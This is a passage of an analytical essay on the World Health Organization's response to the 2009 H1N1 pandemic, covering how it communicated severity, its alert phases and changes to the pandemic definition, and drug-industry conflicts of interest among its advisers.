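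Some people inside WHO seem to have agreed. In April 2010 a reporter in New Delhi asked Samlee Plianbangchang, the director of WHO's South-East Asia office, whether WHO had exaggerated the scare. "Yes, it was," he replied, according to the Times of India, and within hours WHO issued a retraction in his name. Sandman and Lanard also wrote to acquaintances in WHO's regional offices, all of whom thought the pandemic had been mild, though Sandman and Lanard warn against making too much of this informal poll. They go too far in calling WHO's position "lonely", since the Review Committee found that national and regional authorities that assessed severity usually reached conclusions similar to WHO's.

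WHO did not hide the facts either. The briefing note that WHO (2009) published on 28 August reported that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild illness, that the number of severe cases "remains small", and that laboratories had found no sign of a more lethal mutation. This contradicts Klaus Stöhr, WHO's former pandemic planner, who told the BBC in May 2010 that WHO's website was still calling the virus severe at the end of August 2009. A careful reader of the note would have been well informed, but most people heard only that WHO was calling the pandemic "moderate".

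### Staying at Phase 6

The same thing happened with the alert level. WHO's April 2009 plan included a "post-peak" period after Phase 6, when flu had fallen below its peak in "most countries with adequate surveillance" but another wave might still come, so countries were to stay prepared.

By early 2010 the northern wave was receding. The Emergency Committee met on 23 February and noted new transmission in West Africa and the approach of the southern winter. According to Infection Control Today, the committee advised that it was too early to conclude that "all parts of the world" had passed their peak, and mentioned the need to avoid undermining preparations. This was a stricter test than the one in WHO's plan, which required only that most countries with adequate surveillance had passed their peak. West Africa was a poor reason to wait, because the Review Committee singled out Africa for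 gaps in its laboratory monitoring.

The committee met again on 1 June. Two days later Chan reported its unanimous view that the most intense activity "appears likely to have passed for many parts of the world". This wording nearly paraphrases "post-peak", yet WHO stayed at Phase 6. Sandman and Lanard call the decision incomprehensible. WHO's best argument for waiting was that the southern winter might bring another wave, but the post-peak period was designed for that uncertainty.

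On 10 August 2010 Chan announced that the world was moving directly from Phase 6 to the post-pandemic period and that the virus had "largely run its course". Her statement, published as WHO's *H1N1 in post-pandemic period* (2010), credits "pure good luck" for the virus not becoming more lethal, resistance to the main antiviral drug not spreading widely, and the vaccine matching the virus. She was more candid about the outcome than WHO had been for a year, but she did not concede that the pandemic label had been wrong. She told reporters that WHO had been clear from the beginning about the virus's "moderate severity", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO declares flu pandemic over; experts behind response to be revealed* (2010).

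### Why it is hard to lower a warning

If an agency lowers a warning and the danger returns, people will blame it for the deaths. If it keeps the warning up too long, the harm is spread over many people and comes later, when they ignore the next one. So an agency that looks only at the near future will always have a reason to wait another month. Sandman and Lanard argue that this is self-defeating, because a warning level that can only go up soon stops being informative. They compare it to a hurricane forecaster who won't admit that a storm has weakened.

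They suspect three further motives, which they consider common to most organisations. Officials dislike changing a message because it makes them look wrong. Officials also dislike admitting uncertainty, so their first message tends to be too confident, which makes a later change look worse. Once critics attack, any concession feels like admitting defeat. WHO was also reluctant to give offence. Its spokesman Gregory Hartl said that denying the pandemic was "very disrespectful to the people who died from it", and that sentiment would also make it awkward to call the pandemic mild.

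These are guesses about motives, as they say, and the third explains WHO's later conduct better than its earlier conduct. They say WHO missed its moment in July or August 2009, but the "fake pandemic" campaign only took off late that year. Fear of giving in to that campaign might explain why WHO refused to move to post-peak in June 2010, but it can't explain much about the previous summer.

They briefly mention a simpler explanation. Good sources told them that some of WHO's top flu officials sincerely did not think the early waves were mild. If so, those officials were reporting what they believed, and their mistake was as much in judgment as in communication. Even then, WHO should have explained to the public why it had called the first waves of 1918, 1957 and 1968 mild and this one moderate.

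### The figure of 2 billion

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who directs a research centre at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin, told the BMJ's reporters in June 2010 that the problem was "that uncertainty was not communicated", and that WHO's estimate of 2 billion likely cases had no scientific basis. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009), an editorial in WHO's *Bulletin*, had already attributed much of the public's trouble with health statistics to opaque presentation.

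He was wrong about the basis. Planners commonly assumed that a flu pandemic infects 25 to 35 per cent of the world's population, and a third of the 6 billion people Fukuda was counting is 2 billion. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, the lead author of an early study of the outbreak in *Science*, also said in May 2009 that the virus would affect about a third of the world, according to KFF Health News' *Scientific Evidence Supports WHO’s Action To Declare H1N1 Flu Pandemic As ‘Imminent’*. Ferguson sat on the Emergency Committee, so he wasn't a wholly independent check. The basis was thin, because it came from a handful of earlier pandemics, but it was a reasonable starting point for a new virus. In August 2010 Chan cited studies that found 20 to 40 per cent of the population in some areas had caught it.

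He was also partly wrong about the uncertainty. Fukuda introduced the figure on 7 May 2009, before WHO had declared a pandemic, to describe what would happen if a pandemic followed. He asked reporters not to go away saying there was "an estimate that 2 billion will get infected in the next year or so". The Associated Press's *WHO: up to 2 billion people might get swine flu* (2009) reported that the number wasn't a prediction and that nobody could yet say whether the pandemic would be mild or severe, but only in the text below that headline.

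Reporters gradually dropped the qualification as they repeated the figure. By 24 July, an Associated Press story carried in WBUR's *Flu Chief* (2009) presented the figure as WHO's own estimate of how many people might catch the virus within two years, which was very nearly the claim Fukuda had asked reporters not to make. WHO did not keep to the qualification either. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that in the same interview Fukuda had called the figure a reasonable prediction, though he added that it was "really impossible to predict what the future will hold".

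On 4 August a WHO spokeswoman finally gave a range. According to a Reuters report summarised by KFF, an American health policy organisation, she said that a pandemic infects between 15 and 45 per cent of a population, with 2 billion people as the midpoint. In a world of 6.8 billion, that is about 1 billion to 3 billion people. WHO should have led with the range in May, because it conveys the uncertainty far better than a single round number.

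The figure had a bigger flaw, which a range would not have fixed. It was an estimate of infections, and without a death rate, readers could not tell how much harm to expect. If one infected person in a hundred dies, 2 billion infections mean 20 million deaths; if one in ten thousand dies, they mean 200,000. WHO was right not to guess the rate in May 2009, but people who had spent years hearing about bird flu were likely to assume a frightening one. As Sandman and Lanard write, WHO set uncertain lyrics "to a very alarming tune".

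### Press briefings and replies to critics

When media interest peaked in May 2009, more than 45 communications officers were answering enquiries around the clock at WHO's headquarters. WHO disbanded this team in mid-June, just after it declared the pandemic, and kept three full-time officers, later six. The Review Committee called this "an unfortunate decision" and criticised WHO for discontinuing routine press conferences. Chan and her staff testified that WHO lacked the money and people to keep the effort going.

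The committee's wording about the press conferences is too strong. WHO's *Transcript of virtual press conference with Dr Keiji Fukuda* (2009) records one on 7 July, and in its *Transcript of virtual press conference with Kristen Kelleher* (2009), dated 26 November, Kelleher, a communications officer, welcomes reporters to "our weekly virtual press briefing". So the briefings either never stopped entirely or stopped and later resumed. The loss of staff is harder to dispute. In July and August, when the data from the southern hemisphere were coming in and WHO most needed to explain that the situation had changed, it had a fraction of the staff who had spread the original alarm.

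WHO was also slow to answer critics. The accusation that it had rushed to Phase 6 to benefit drug companies appeared in the media in July 2009, but WHO did not respond until 3 December. Senior communications staff told the Review Committee that answering every accusation would have wasted scarce resources. That policy was sensible for blog posts, but the committee noted that some of the criticism came from standard news sources and that some of it was right. WHO had altered a web page without saying so and had withheld its advisers' names. The committee concluded that WHO's reluctance to admit these things weakened its denials of false accusations.

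WHO's guidelines may have contributed to the poor explanation of the pandemic. They rested on five principles: planning, transparency, announcing early, trust and listening. These cover when to raise an alarm but not when to lower it.

### Whether calling it mild could have cost lives

WHO's defenders can reply that the virus might have become far more lethal, as the 1918 virus did within six months of its first wave. If WHO had called the 2009 virus mild that summer, governments might have cut their preparations and people at risk might have refused the vaccine, and some of them would have died. WHO also knew very little about how the virus was affecting poor countries, and Chan had warned on 29 April that influenza could kill more people there.

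This is a good argument for continuing to make vaccine and watch the virus, as Sandman and Lanard accept, but a weaker one for the word "moderate". A description of the first wave concerns the past, so WHO could have given one while warning about the second, as it had already done on 11 May, when it knew much less.

The public might not have heard the warning even if WHO had given it. Sandman and Lanard themselves describe how reporters dropped Fukuda's caveat about the 2 billion figure, and the same reporters might well have turned "It's mild, but" into "WHO says swine flu is mild". Sandman and Lanard recommend correcting the coverage at each later briefing until the message gets through. That might have worked, but they offer no evidence that it would have, and WHO had just sent most of its press team back to their old jobs.

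They answer that many countries' vaccination campaigns failed badly even though WHO never called the pandemic mild, because people decided for themselves that it was. By then, they argue, refusing to say so only made the rest of WHO's advice less believable. This seems right to me for rich countries in the winter of 2009–10, although nobody can know how many more people would have skipped the vaccine if WHO had agreed with them. The arguments are more evenly balanced for July and August 2009. Data from the southern hemisphere were encouraging, but the northern autumn was still to come, and I can see why an official with 1918 in mind would have hesitated to call the pandemic mild.

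The reply is weak by June 2010. A late, severe wave was still possible, since the 1968 pandemic had hit Europe harder in its second winter than in its first. But if WHO had kept Phase 6 in place for that reason, it would have waited for the northern winter of 2010–11 before declaring the pandemic over, and it did so in August 2010.

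## Did WHO change the definition of a pandemic?

Wolfgang Wodarg told the Strasbourg hearing in January 2010 that WHO could call a mild flu a pandemic only because it had just lowered the threshold. WHO replied that its definition had never changed. The dispute concerns WHO's influenza plans of 1999, 2005 and 2009 and a sentence on its website. Neither account is consistent with these four texts.

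### The sentence on the website

The best history of the sentence is Peter Doshi's *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, which WHO's own *Bulletin* published in 2011. Doshi, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that since 2003 WHO's pandemic preparedness page had opened by saying that a flu pandemic occurs when a new virus appears to which people have no immunity, causing several epidemics around the world at once "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

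On 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, WHO shortened the sentence to say that a pandemic "may occur" when a new influenza virus appears to which people have no immunity. WHO had declared an international health emergency nine days earlier and would declare the pandemic five weeks later.

The Council of Europe's inquiry cited this edit as evidence that WHO had removed the need to show that the disease was severe. But WHO deleted the mention of epidemics around the world along with the mention of deaths, so the sentence no longer described a pandemic, only the circumstances in which one might start. Someone who wanted to lower the threshold would have left a threshold in place. The edit looks more like a hurried repair by staff who had just learned from a journalist that their page didn't fit the outbreak.

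WHO then defended itself badly. In January 2010 it stated that the phrase was "never part of the formal definition", that it had never sent the phrase to member states, and that the document had been on its website "for some months". Doshi points out that the phrase had been at the top of the page for more than six years and matched WHO's descriptions of pandemics in documents from 2004, 2005 and 2008. In another 2005 document, *Ten things you need to know about pandemic influenza*, WHO had written that "large numbers of deaths will occur". A WHO communications officer did not admit to "confusing descriptions and definitions" until June 2010.

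*Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, a commentary on Doshi's article by the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, attributed the misunderstanding to "less informed readers" who had assumed that every pandemic would kill on that scale. This is unfair to the readers, because WHO had written that a pandemic results in enormous numbers of deaths, and they read that statement correctly.

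The Review Committee thought the old wording was understandable given what experts expected of H5N1, although Doshi notes that the sentence was already on WHO's page in early 2003, when only 18 human cases of H5N1 were known. The committee accepted that WHO needed to correct the page, but found that doing so without notice or explanation had invited suspicion that WHO was secretly changing the definition.

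### What the plans required

WHO declared the pandemic using the Phase 6 criteria in its influenza plan, not the web page. Doshi's main finding is that WHO could not have changed its formal definition of pandemic influenza because it had never written one. When asked about this, officials referred reporters to the plans, but Doshi found that all three editions defined only phases.

He is very nearly right. In the background chapter of *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009), the plan in force when it declared the pandemic, WHO wrote what looks like a definition. "An influenza pandemic occurs when" an animal virus starts to pass steadily from person to person and causes community-wide outbreaks. This leaves out deaths. But WHO went on to write that such a virus "has the potential to spread worldwide, causing a pandemic". The two sentences are inconsistent, because the first describes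 a pandemic that has already occurred and the second describes one that may still happen.

The better question is whether WHO changed its criteria for declaring a pandemic, which it did in 2005 and again in 2009. Understanding those changes requires two terms from virology.

Virologists sort influenza A viruses into subtypes by two surface proteins, haemagglutinin and neuraminidase, the H and N in names such as H5N1. In an ordinary year the virus changes a little within its subtype, and people keep some protection from earlier infections. WHO's *Influenza Pandemic Plan* (1999) traced past pandemics to a larger change, in which a virus with a haemagglutinin of a different subtype began to spread among people who had few or no antibodies to it.

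When two flu viruses infect the same cell, they can exchange whole genes and produce a virus, called a reassortant, that combines, for example, human and pig genes. Some reassortants belong to a subtype new to humans. Others, including the 2009 virus, have the same H and N numbers as a virus that people catch every winter, but differ from it so much that existing antibodies don't recognise them.

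WHO (2005) replaced the 1999 plan after H5N1 had become established in Asian poultry. The table compares the wording of the plans with that of the web page.

| Text | Which virus counted | How far it had to spread | How severe it had to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's 1999 plan | One with a new haemagglutinin subtype compared with recent epidemic strains | Several outbreaks in at least one country, and spread to others | Serious illness and death likely in at least one segment of the population |
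| Web page from 2003, as Doshi quotes it | A new virus to which people have no immunity | Several epidemics worldwide at the same time | "Enormous numbers of deaths and illness" |
| WHO's 2005 plan, Phase 6 | A subtype that had not circulated in humans for at least several decades | Increased and sustained transmission in the general population | No requirement |
| WHO's 2009 plan, Phase 6 | An animal virus or a human-animal reassortant | Sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region and in a country of another region | No requirement; WHO was to assess severity separately |
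| Web page from 4 May 2009, as Doshi quotes it | A new virus to which people have no immunity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

WHO dropped severity from its criteria for declaring a pandemic in 2005, four years before swine flu. The 2005 plan kept severity of illness only as one factor that WHO might weigh when distinguishing Phases 3, 4 and 5. In 2009 WHO removed it from the phases altogether and undertook to assess it separately. Critics who dated the change to May 2009 were looking at the wrong document. But WHO's assurance that nothing had changed was also misleading, because in 1999 it had said it would declare a pandemic only when serious illness and death were likely.

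The 1999 test was also much weaker than the sentence on the website, since it required serious illness in "at least one segment of the population". Previously healthy young adults were dying in Mexico, so WHO could have argued in June 2009 that the new virus met it.

The 2009 change concerned the type of virus. WHO's 2005 plan defined a "new" virus as a subtype absent from humans for several decades, and H1N1 viruses had been circulating since 1977. Doshi, following an earlier article by Gross, concludes that the 2009 virus would not have counted as a pandemic virus under the 2005 plan. It did count under the 2009 plan, as an animal virus or a reassortant. Wodarg was therefore literally right that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had recently relaxed its criteria, but the relaxed criterion had nothing to do with how many people the virus killed.

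WHO's defenders have a good argument against the literal reading, because the rule about subtypes was a stand-in for immunity. WHO's own footnote shows this by defining a subtype as new if it had not circulated for decades and the great majority of people "therefore" lacked immunity. The rule needed rewriting, because taken literally it meant that even an H1N1 virus as deadly as that of 1918 could not have caused a pandemic in 2009, since a milder H1N1 was already circulating.

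It's less clear that the 2009 virus met the purpose of the old rule. The antibody tests that Fukuda cited suggested that it did, but Doshi, like Wodarg, points to how few elderly people fell ill. Officials working from the 2005 plan could have argued either way. This weakens Margaret Chan's claim that WHO had raised the alert on criteria that are hard to bend. The 2009 criteria were hard to bend once written, but WHO had rewritten them that same year.

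### When WHO wrote the new criteria

An annex to the 2009 plan gives a dated history of the work, so anyone can check Chan's claim that WHO had finalised the criteria in February 2009. A working group first met in Geneva on 27–29 November 2007 and set up five task forces. A consultation in May 2008 broadly agreed on the main recommendations. WHO opened the draft to public comment from 15 October to 15 November 2008, and 428 people from 66 countries asked to review it. By January 2009 staff had produced a ninth draft that incorporated the comments.

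The last step listed in the annex is "Internal WHO Clearance", which WHO dated February to April 2009, and a footnote in the executive summary cites a web page accessed on 23 March. So the document was not finished in February, and WHO would have done better to say that the drafting was complete by then but the paperwork was not.

The discrepancy doesn't help the critics much. WHO had been working on the revision for well over a year when laboratories identified the virus in April 2009. The annex has no separate date for the wording of Phase 6, so someone could have altered it during clearance. But hundreds of outsiders had asked to see the draft the previous autumn, and a late rewrite of the central table would have been easy to expose. Bird flu is enough to explain the new wording, since it had made planners think about animal viruses that adapt to spread among people. In the same plan,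 WHO warned countries not to prepare for H5N1 alone and listed swine influenza among the animal viruses already known to infect humans.

The order of events in spring 2009 also counts against the idea that the web edit cleared the way for the declaration. WHO's plan grouped Phases 5 and 6 together and recommended the same actions for both, with a shift from preparing to responding. WHO moved to Phase 5 on 29 April, so under its own plan it had asked the world to respond to a pandemic five days before it edited the website.

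As WHO said, nobody rewrote the rules because of swine flu, and the sentence on its website was never one of them. But its critics were right that the rules had changed, that the public had good reason to think a pandemic meant mass death, and that WHO had described its own records inaccurately when they challenged it.

### Whether spread is enough

The *Bulletin* printed several replies to Doshi in the same issue. In one, *The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive*, Heath Kelly, who worked at an infectious diseases laboratory in Melbourne, answered that epidemiologists already had a definition. He quoted a standard dictionary of epidemiology, which defines a pandemic as an epidemic "occurring worldwide, or over a very wide area", that crosses borders and usually affects many people. The definition includes nothing about immunity, virology or severity. By that standard, Kelly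 wrote, 2009 was a classical pandemic that turned out much less severe than many had expected, and WHO declared it several weeks late.

Kelly saw that the dictionary definition would make every year a pandemic year, because seasonal flu also crosses borders and infects great numbers of people every winter. He therefore added that in a true influenza pandemic the virus spreads almost simultaneously in both hemispheres, which means out of season in one of them. The addition is sensible, but it isn't in the dictionary, so the definition is a little more elusive than his title suggests. WHO had solved the same problem in its phases by specifying that the virus must be a newly arrived animal virus or reassortant. Seasonal strains don't qualify, however widely they spread, because they descend from the previous year's human strains.

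Doshi objects to such definitions because of how governments use them. Governments have special plans for pandemics, separate from their ordinary flu programmes, on the assumption that a pandemic needs a different response. He argues that if the definition of a pandemic doesn't include severity, there is no reason to have separate plans. In 2009 governments mounted "extraordinary and costly responses to what turned out to be mostly ordinary disease" because they based their response on a virologist's distinction between new and familiar viruses.

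In *Pandemic influenza and its definitional implications*, Daniel Barnett (2011), of the Johns Hopkins school of public health, agreed that the dispute was about more than wording. In Doshi's favour, he added that research on risk suggests people are more likely to protect themselves when they believe a threat is severe and concerns them. But he thought severity could not work as a worldwide trigger. The same virus may overwhelm one country and barely trouble another with better hospitals or a less vulnerable population, so WHO would struggle to find a single standard. He preferred to keep geography and virology as the basis for the global declaration and to use measures of severity within countries.

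Luc Bonneux and Wim Van Damme, whose reply appeared beside Barnett's, wanted fewer pandemic plans and definitions. They argued that health authorities should build up general capacity and respond to the virulence they observe. This was good advice for the autumn of 2009, when officials had virulence to observe, but it was harder to follow in May, because vaccine takes months to make. They also claimed that there was no reason to expect any coming pandemic to be worse than those of 1957 and 1968. That is too strong, because the 2009 plan's table of twentieth-century pandemics also lists the one of 1918, and WHO put the deaths in 1918–19 at 20 to 50 million.

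### A separate measure of severity

In May 2009, before it declared the pandemic, WHO considered adding a severity index to its phases but decided that an index would be too complex. Doshi contrasts the phases with the hurricane scale, on which a higher category means a stronger storm. WHO's phases ran from 1 to 6 without indicating severity, and people who heard that the world had reached the top of the scale could hardly be expected to know that. Chan told the Review Committee in September 2010 that WHO had introduced phases in 1999 so that it could raise the level of alert without undue public alarm. "In reality, it had the opposite effect," she said.

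Fukuda explained the reluctance at the committee's first meeting, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response*. He said WHO had always recognised that severity mattered, but that it is difficult to define and even harder to measure quickly, not least because it varies between populations. WHO tried to address severity but did not delay decisions to do so.

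Fukuda's objection justifies declaring a pandemic without waiting for a severity estimate, but it doesn't justify publishing no estimate at all, because an index can carry a wide margin of error and change every week. Kelly argued that an index would have let WHO declare the pandemic promptly on spread alone while governments based their vaccine decisions on severity. They might then have ordered much less vaccine, or none, as the evidence came in. He probably expects too much of an index for the earliest orders, which governments placed in May, before it could have been very informative. That doubt doesn't apply to later orders or to governments' decisions to keep to their orders.

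The Review Committee reached a similar view. It recommended that WHO develop measures to assess the severity of every influenza epidemic, and held that this did not require a definition of a pandemic that depended on anything but spread. WHO went on to develop the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, or PISA, which Pung and Lee (2019), in *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework*, describe from the experience of Singapore's health ministry. Officials rate an epidemic on three separate indicators:

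- transmissibility, or how many people fall ill each week
- seriousness of disease, or how ill an infected person becomes
- impact, or the strain on hospitals and society.

For the first two, Singapore compares each week's figures with those of the previous two years. An average below the 70th percentile counts as low, one from the 70th to the 90th as moderate, and one above the 90th as high. Officials also give a confidence level for each rating. In the fourth week of 2018 they rated transmissibility high and both seriousness and impact low. Many of WHO's critics wished it had said roughly this in 2009, and a single phase number could not have expressed it.

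The Singapore figures also support some of Fukuda's caution. Singapore rates impact by a weekly count of laboratory-confirmed flu patients who died or entered intensive care, with six as the threshold for a high alert. Between 2011 and 2017 the count set off 19 high alerts, only four of which came before a sustained period of high activity. Another measure of seriousness, the share of emergency patients with respiratory infections whom hospitals admitted, rose sharply during the 2009 pandemic. Pung and Lee warn that such rises may partly reflect worried patients and doctors who were readier to admit people because there was a pandemic. If so, the official alarm would have raised one of the measures used to judge whether it was justified.

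The definition of a pandemic can leave out severity, as Kelly and the Review Committee wanted, so long as declaring one does not automatically trigger expensive measures. But in 2009, declaring Phase 6 triggered national plans made for a catastrophe, as Flynn had complained. WHO knew that countries tied their plans to its phases, because it had designed the phases as a framework for those plans. When it dropped severity from the criteria for a pandemic in 2005, it did not make sure that governments revised plans that assumed a catastrophe.

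WHO has since loosened the link between its pandemic phases and national responses. In its *Guidance for pandemic preparedness*, the global phases only describe how a pandemic emerges and spreads. They "are not linked to actions" by national authorities, who are to scale their response to the severity they find. A phase declaration therefore no longer leads automatically to a vaccine order. Health ministers must still decide, as they did in May 2009, whether to buy vaccine before anyone can measure how dangerous the virus is, but they can no longer cite Phase 6 as the reason.

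## Did drug company money influence WHO?

WHO did not rewrite its pandemic criteria because of swine flu, but its advisers could still have had a financial reason to favour an alarm. In June 2010 Deborah Cohen of the BMJ and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, made the most detailed case for that suspicion. They showed that some advisers had taken money from drug companies and that WHO had not told the public. It is plausible but unproven that this money influenced WHO's 2004 advice on stockpiling antiviral drugs, and unlikely that it influenced the 2009 declaration.

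### A flu group that drug makers paid for

In the small print of its 1999 pandemic plan, WHO credited six authors, who had worked with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza (ESWI), a group of flu researchers founded in 1992. WHO did not mention that ESWI got all its money from Roche and other makers of flu drugs. Two of the six, René Snacken and Daniel Lavanchy, had taken part in Roche-sponsored events the year before, according to marketing material the journalists saw. Snacken worked for the Belgian health ministry at the time, and Lavanchy worked for WHO.

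ESWI lobbied openly. In its policy plan for 2006–10, it set out to persuade governments to stockpile antivirals and to encourage companies to plan production in advance. It also offered to bring officials and industry together "to establish pandemic vaccine and antivirals contracts". In the marketing plan for its flu drug, Roche aimed to "align Roche with credible third party advocates".

Albert Osterhaus, the Dutch virologist who chaired ESWI, told Butler that a "clear firewall" separated the group from its funders, and that it listed them on its website. The listing answers the charge that ESWI hid its funding, but it doesn't excuse WHO, because health officials reading the 1999 plan had no reason to check who funded a group with "scientific" in its name.

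It is hard to see what the companies gained from the 1999 plan itself. It was the only one of WHO's three pandemic plans that made severe illness a condition of declaring a pandemic, and a group that wanted pandemics to be easy to declare would not have wanted that condition.

ESWI also lobbied mainly governments, which makes commercial sense because governments buy vaccine and WHO mostly doesn't. If companies influenced anyone, it is more likely to have been health ministries than WHO. But Paul Flynn declined to judge the member states in his report for the Council of Europe, and the Review Committee under Harvey Fineberg stated that it was not assessing the performance of individual countries.

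### The 2004 guidance on antivirals

Two new flu drugs, Roche's Tamiflu (oseltamivir) and GlaxoSmithKline's Relenza (zanamivir), came to market in 1999. In October 2002 WHO brought experts to Geneva to work out how countries should use vaccines and antivirals in a pandemic. Representatives of Roche and the vaccine maker Aventis Pasteur attended. Osterhaus, Fred Hayden and Karl Nicholson, three scientists who had lent their names to Tamiflu's marketing material, also attended.

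WHO published the guidelines in 2004. Hayden wrote the annex on antivirals, and he confirmed to the journalists that Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. GSK had paid him until 2002. In 2003 he was also a main author on a Roche-sponsored study, which reported that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions for flu by 60 per cent. Cochrane Collaboration reviewers later could not verify that figure.

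Arnold Monto, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, wrote the annex on vaccines. He had declared fees and research support from Roche and GSK. Nicholson, of Leicester University, wrote a general annex on pandemic influenza. He had accepted travel money and honorariums from both companies, though he said his financial dealings with Roche had ended in 2001.

These scientists did not hide their ties. Monto and Nicholson had declared theirs in medical journals, and both said that WHO required declaration forms. Hayden said that participants had filled out such forms for the 2002 meeting. He told the journalists that he strongly supported transparency, partly so that readers could judge an annex by a named author. WHO published the guidelines without listing the scientists' interests.

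When the journalists asked for the declaration forms, WHO passed the request to the office of Director-General Margaret Chan. WHO later told the journalists, "We put in a request on your behalf but it was not granted." Yet rules WHO had adopted in 2003 allowed the Director-General's office to release declarations if someone questioned a meeting's objectivity.

The 2003 rules also recommended that people with a conflict of interest stay out of the work it affected. The Geneva meeting took place before the rules existed, but WHO published Hayden's annex the year after they were issued. Chris Del Mar, a Cochrane reviewer who sat on WHO's own vaccine advisory group, said it would be "reprehensible" if drug makers had been paying people who wrote guidance promoting their drugs. Hayden had confirmed that the makers had been paying him.

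The conclusion that Cohen and Carter quote is cautious. WHO told countries to "consider developing plans" for making antivirals available, and said that those wanting to use the drugs "will need to stockpile in advance" because supplies were so limited. The second statement was true. Bias would more likely have shown in how the author treated the evidence that the drugs worked, which regulators had found thin. Pekka Kurki, who helped assess Tamiflu for the European Medicines Agency, said its effects were "clear but not very impressive" and that its impact on serious complications was unknown. Cohen and Carter did not compare the annex with what an author without ties might have written, so they could not show that Roche's money had altered it.

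Their reporting does point to another explanation, fear of a pandemic. In 1999 the expert advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, and the agency's managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, the FDA statistician on the case, said the managers wanted a drug on the market in case of a pandemic. "It wasn't a scientific decision," he said. This is one former employee's account, but if he was right, fear of a pandemic was enough to make officials overrule their scientists, and WHO might have recommended antivirals no matter who wrote the annex.

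Roche profited from WHO's support. In an advertisement at ESWI's 2005 conference, it claimed that antivirals would "initially be the principal medical intervention" in a pandemic, and cited WHO's plan as the source. Whether the drugs were worth their price is a separate question, but WHO's name helped to sell them, so readers needed to know who had paid the author.

### The secret committee

The 2004 guidance was already five years old when the new virus appeared. The charge against the declaration itself concerned the Emergency Committee. In June 2010 Cohen and Carter wrote that the chair, John Mackenzie, was the only one of its 16 members whose name was known outside WHO.

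According to WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 19* (December 2009), members signed a confidentiality agreement, declared their interests and were unpaid, and Chan made the final decisions. WHO said that secrecy protected the members from outside pressure, and Chan added in *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* that they had welcomed it.

Keeping the committee's membership secret can't have protected members much from drug companies. WHO drew the committee from a roster of about 160 experts, few of whom specialised in influenza, and a company that was already paying a flu scientist did not need a membership list to find him. The journalists asked about 15 flu experts on the roster whether they were members. Members weren't allowed to say yes, but five people on or near the roster said no, which left fewer candidates. Monto's biography on the website of an American medical society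 stated that he was a member. The journalists also identified John Wood, of a British laboratory that tests vaccines, and Masato Tashiro, a Japanese government virologist. A vaccine maker could have learned as much by email as the two reporters did. The secrecy mainly kept the public from examining members' interests.

WHO was also inconsistent about disclosure. It published summaries of interests for its vaccine advisory group, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts. It also published the names, affiliations and interests of the panel that wrote its 2009 guidelines on antivirals, which suggests that its practice had improved since 2004. David Salisbury, who chaired the vaccine group, said that because his members were the only ones publicly named, journalists blamed and abused them for decisions they had not made. He thought secrecy was justified if publicity might put people in danger,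 as in discussions of bioterrorism, but not for flu.

The Review Committee attributed the secrecy over the Emergency Committee's membership to WHO's usual practice. WHO normally named the members of an expert committee when its work ended, often at the end of a one-day meeting. It followed the same practice with the Emergency Committee, which sat for more than 15 months. The reviewers called the wish to shield members from pressure understandable, but found that withholding the names had "paradoxically fed suspicions" that WHO was hiding something.

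### What the list showed

WHO released the names of its Emergency Committee on 10 August 2010, the day Chan declared the pandemic over. The list had 14 members and one adviser, and six of the 15 had declared an interest. Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee* reproduced the declarations at the time, and they remain on WHO's page *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*.

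| Expert | Declared interest | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Cox, US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Support from the drug industry's international federation for flu vaccine and virus work | Her research unit |
| Arnold Monto, University of Michigan | Consultancies for GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, each worth under $10,000; a Sanofi Pasteur grant for a vaccine trial | Monto himself; his research unit for the grant |
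| Claude Thibeault, aviation doctor | Consultant medical adviser to the International Air Transport Association since 2004 | Thibeault himself |
| John Wood, UK National Institute for Biological Standards and Control | Contract research for Sanofi Pasteur, CSL, Novartis, Powdermed and the industry federation | His research unit |
| Maria Zambon, UK Health Protection Agency | Contract work for vaccine makers including Sanofi, Novartis, CSL, Baxter and GSK | Her institution |
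| Neil Ferguson, Imperial College London (adviser) | Consultancies for Roche, Novartis and GSK that ended in 2007, worth under $7,000 that year | Ferguson himself |

Only Monto and Ferguson had declared personal payments from drug companies. Three others ran public laboratories that did paid work for industry, and Thibeault's ties were to airlines, which lose money when people are afraid to travel. The list therefore contradicts Mike Hancock's claim to the Council of Europe's Assembly in June 2010 that nearly all of WHO's advisers were or had been paid by drug companies.

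The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors declare links to drug companies* (2010) blurred the distinction between payments to experts and payments to their institutions when it reported that four further experts had "received financial support from the pharmaceutical industry". For Cox, Wood and Zambon, the money went to their institutions. Such funding can still influence an expert, because the head of a laboratory has reason to keep its clients happy, but it is different from a consultant's fee. The Bureau also implied that its reporting had forced WHO to publish the names. WHO had already promised to release them when the committee finished its work, and it did so, though the exposure may have made it harder to back out.

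The disclosure had gaps. WHO's summary gives no dates for Monto's consultancies, so it did not show that GSK had paid him $3,000 in speaker's fees during the last three quarters of 2009, when he was advising on the pandemic. Cohen and Carter had found the payment in figures GSK published in the United States. WHO also corrected Ferguson's entry after publication because he sent in more information.

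WHO decided that none of the six interests was serious enough to exclude anyone from all or part of the committee's work. It published this conclusion without giving reasons. Fineberg had told the BMJ that for experts whose judgment influences policy, "revealing is not enough", yet his committee recorded WHO's decision without saying whether it agreed, though it did find that WHO had not managed the potential conflicts in a timely way.

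There is good reason to doubt that these interests decided the outcome. According to Keiji Fukuda, the experts were unanimous, so the ten members without ties to drug companies agreed with the four who had them. Representatives of eight badly affected countries also joined the meeting that discussed the declaration, so that the committee would hear any reservations.

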